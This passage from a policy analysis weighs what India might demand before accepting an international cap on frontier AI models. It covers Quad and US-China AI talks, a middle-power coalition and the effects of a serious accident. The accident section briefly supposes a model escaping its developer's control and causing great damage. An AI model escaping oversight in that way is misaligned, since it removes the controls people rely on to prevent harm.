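The United States could provide most of what India wants, including chips, models and recognition as a trusted partner. But it already gives India much of this without asking for a limit in return. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026) reports that the leaders of the United States, India, Japan and Australia backed a programme to spread "trusted" AI across the Indo-Pacific at their 17 November meeting in Manila. Archis Mohan's *Quad leaders back $85 mn AI push, Mumbai business forum* puts the programme's fund at $85 million. The press release does not mention limiting frontier models.

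Washington has an interest in steering India away from Chinese technology, so it has reason to keep providing access without asking for anything in return. India would therefore expect more than access if the United States later asked it to accept a cap. The obvious addition is reliability, because the June 2026 cut-off showed that Washington could withdraw models without warning.

Relations between India and the United States are also less settled than they were under Bush. Archis Mohan reported that they had deteriorated so much that India could not host the Quad summit in 2025 or 2026. Modi and Trump plan to meet at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December.

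American policy could change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take their seats in January. One Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But she speaks only for herself, and Congress can regulate American companies but cannot negotiate with India. An agreement with India would probably need an American president who wanted it, as in 2005.

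### An offer from Washington and Beijing together

The United States and China began talks on AI in New York on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to the former ambassador. At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the White House's term, while *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

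On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

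None of this limits what anyone may train. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He has also called the case for a slowdown a "hoax". According to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. But the former ambassador writes that Beijing sees the American debate about slowing down as a disguised attempt to contain China. A Chinese state newspaper called Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down a "Cold War script". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in December.

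The former ambassador fears what he calls a "G2 overlay", in which the United States and China write the rules on frontier risk for everyone. He points out that risk-reduction agreements between the leading nuclear powers became the basis for discriminatory controls on other countries. He wants India to welcome any American and Chinese step that makes AI safer, insist that wider rules be multilateral, and ask for a place in the arrangements for reporting incidents. That last request seems achievable. A place in those arrangements would give India early warning of dangerous incidents without slowing either government's response.

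Chinese consent would matter much more than it did in 2008. India needed it once, when the NSG adopted the waiver by consensus. After that, India could buy uranium and reactors from other members whether or not China approved. An AI cap would need China's agreement from the start, since the United States is unlikely to restrain its companies while Chinese companies keep developing frontier AI. If the two powers ran the treaty as the MIRI draft proposes, China would also keep a veto over India's later requests and could demand the same terms for Pakistan each time.

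An American promise to persuade other countries, which was enough in 2008, would therefore help India little. India would need the treaty itself to guarantee its seat, any exemptions and its right to buy chips, so that China could not reopen them later. It would have to secure these terms during negotiations, because the United States and China would have less reason to grant them once the treaty was in force.

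### An offer from a group of middle powers

Some people at the New Delhi summit hoped that countries outside the American and Chinese camps would form a coalition. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral, argued that governments and hospitals should not depend on foreign suppliers who could switch off their AI. But Nolan reported that the summit made little progress towards one.

A group without the United States and China would struggle to compensate India for accepting a cap, because the remaining countries together hold only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands control essential steps in making chips, so they could affect India's supply. But they would find it hard to guarantee deliveries against American wishes, because many advanced chips are American designs and come under American export rules.

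A treaty among middle powers alone would also leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain. The ozone agreement shows that India can win good terms without a great power's backing, but the United States and the other large CFC producers had already agreed to limit themselves. India would gain little safety from a cap on its own models and those of Japan or Brazil while the United States and China kept developing theirs without one.

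Middle powers could still draft terms before the United States and China are ready to negotiate. They could agree on a formula for sharing computing power, test inspection methods on their own data centres, and offer a text that Washington and Beijing had not written. They can also talk to both sides. The Standard reported that Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China days after signing a Pax Silica declaration, and that Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. India would have more influence in such a group than in talks led by Washington and Beijing, and if the others later adopted the text, India would have helped write the rules.

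### How a serious accident could change India's calculation

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes on the battlefield would recur until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The incidents of summer 2026 prompted a smaller reconsideration, helping to put AI safety on the agenda of the September summit. In India, they appear to have made the government more interested in regulating AI at home, but not in accepting an international cap.

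A disaster in India would put far more pressure on ministers. The Bhopal gas leak of 1984 was still shaping India's law on nuclear suppliers' liability 26 years later, which suggests that ministers might direct that pressure at foreign companies. If a foreign model caused deaths in India, voters would probably demand compensation and tighter control of imported AI. A treaty that restrained the foreign developer would be popular, but one that placed the same limits on Indian companies might not be.

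The cause of the disaster would matter as much as its size. If a model escaped its developer's control and did great damage without anyone intending it, Indian ministers could conclude that no country was safe with such systems, including their own. They might then accept a cap for much less in return. But if a hostile government or terrorist group used AI to attack India, the armed forces would want more powerful models for defence. Similarly, China's nuclear test in 1964 led many Indians to demand a bomb of their own.

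A severe accident could also weaken India's bargaining position. The United States and China might impose a cap within weeks and tell other countries to accept it. India would have little time to negotiate a seat or a supply of chips, and few governments would sympathise if it held out for them.
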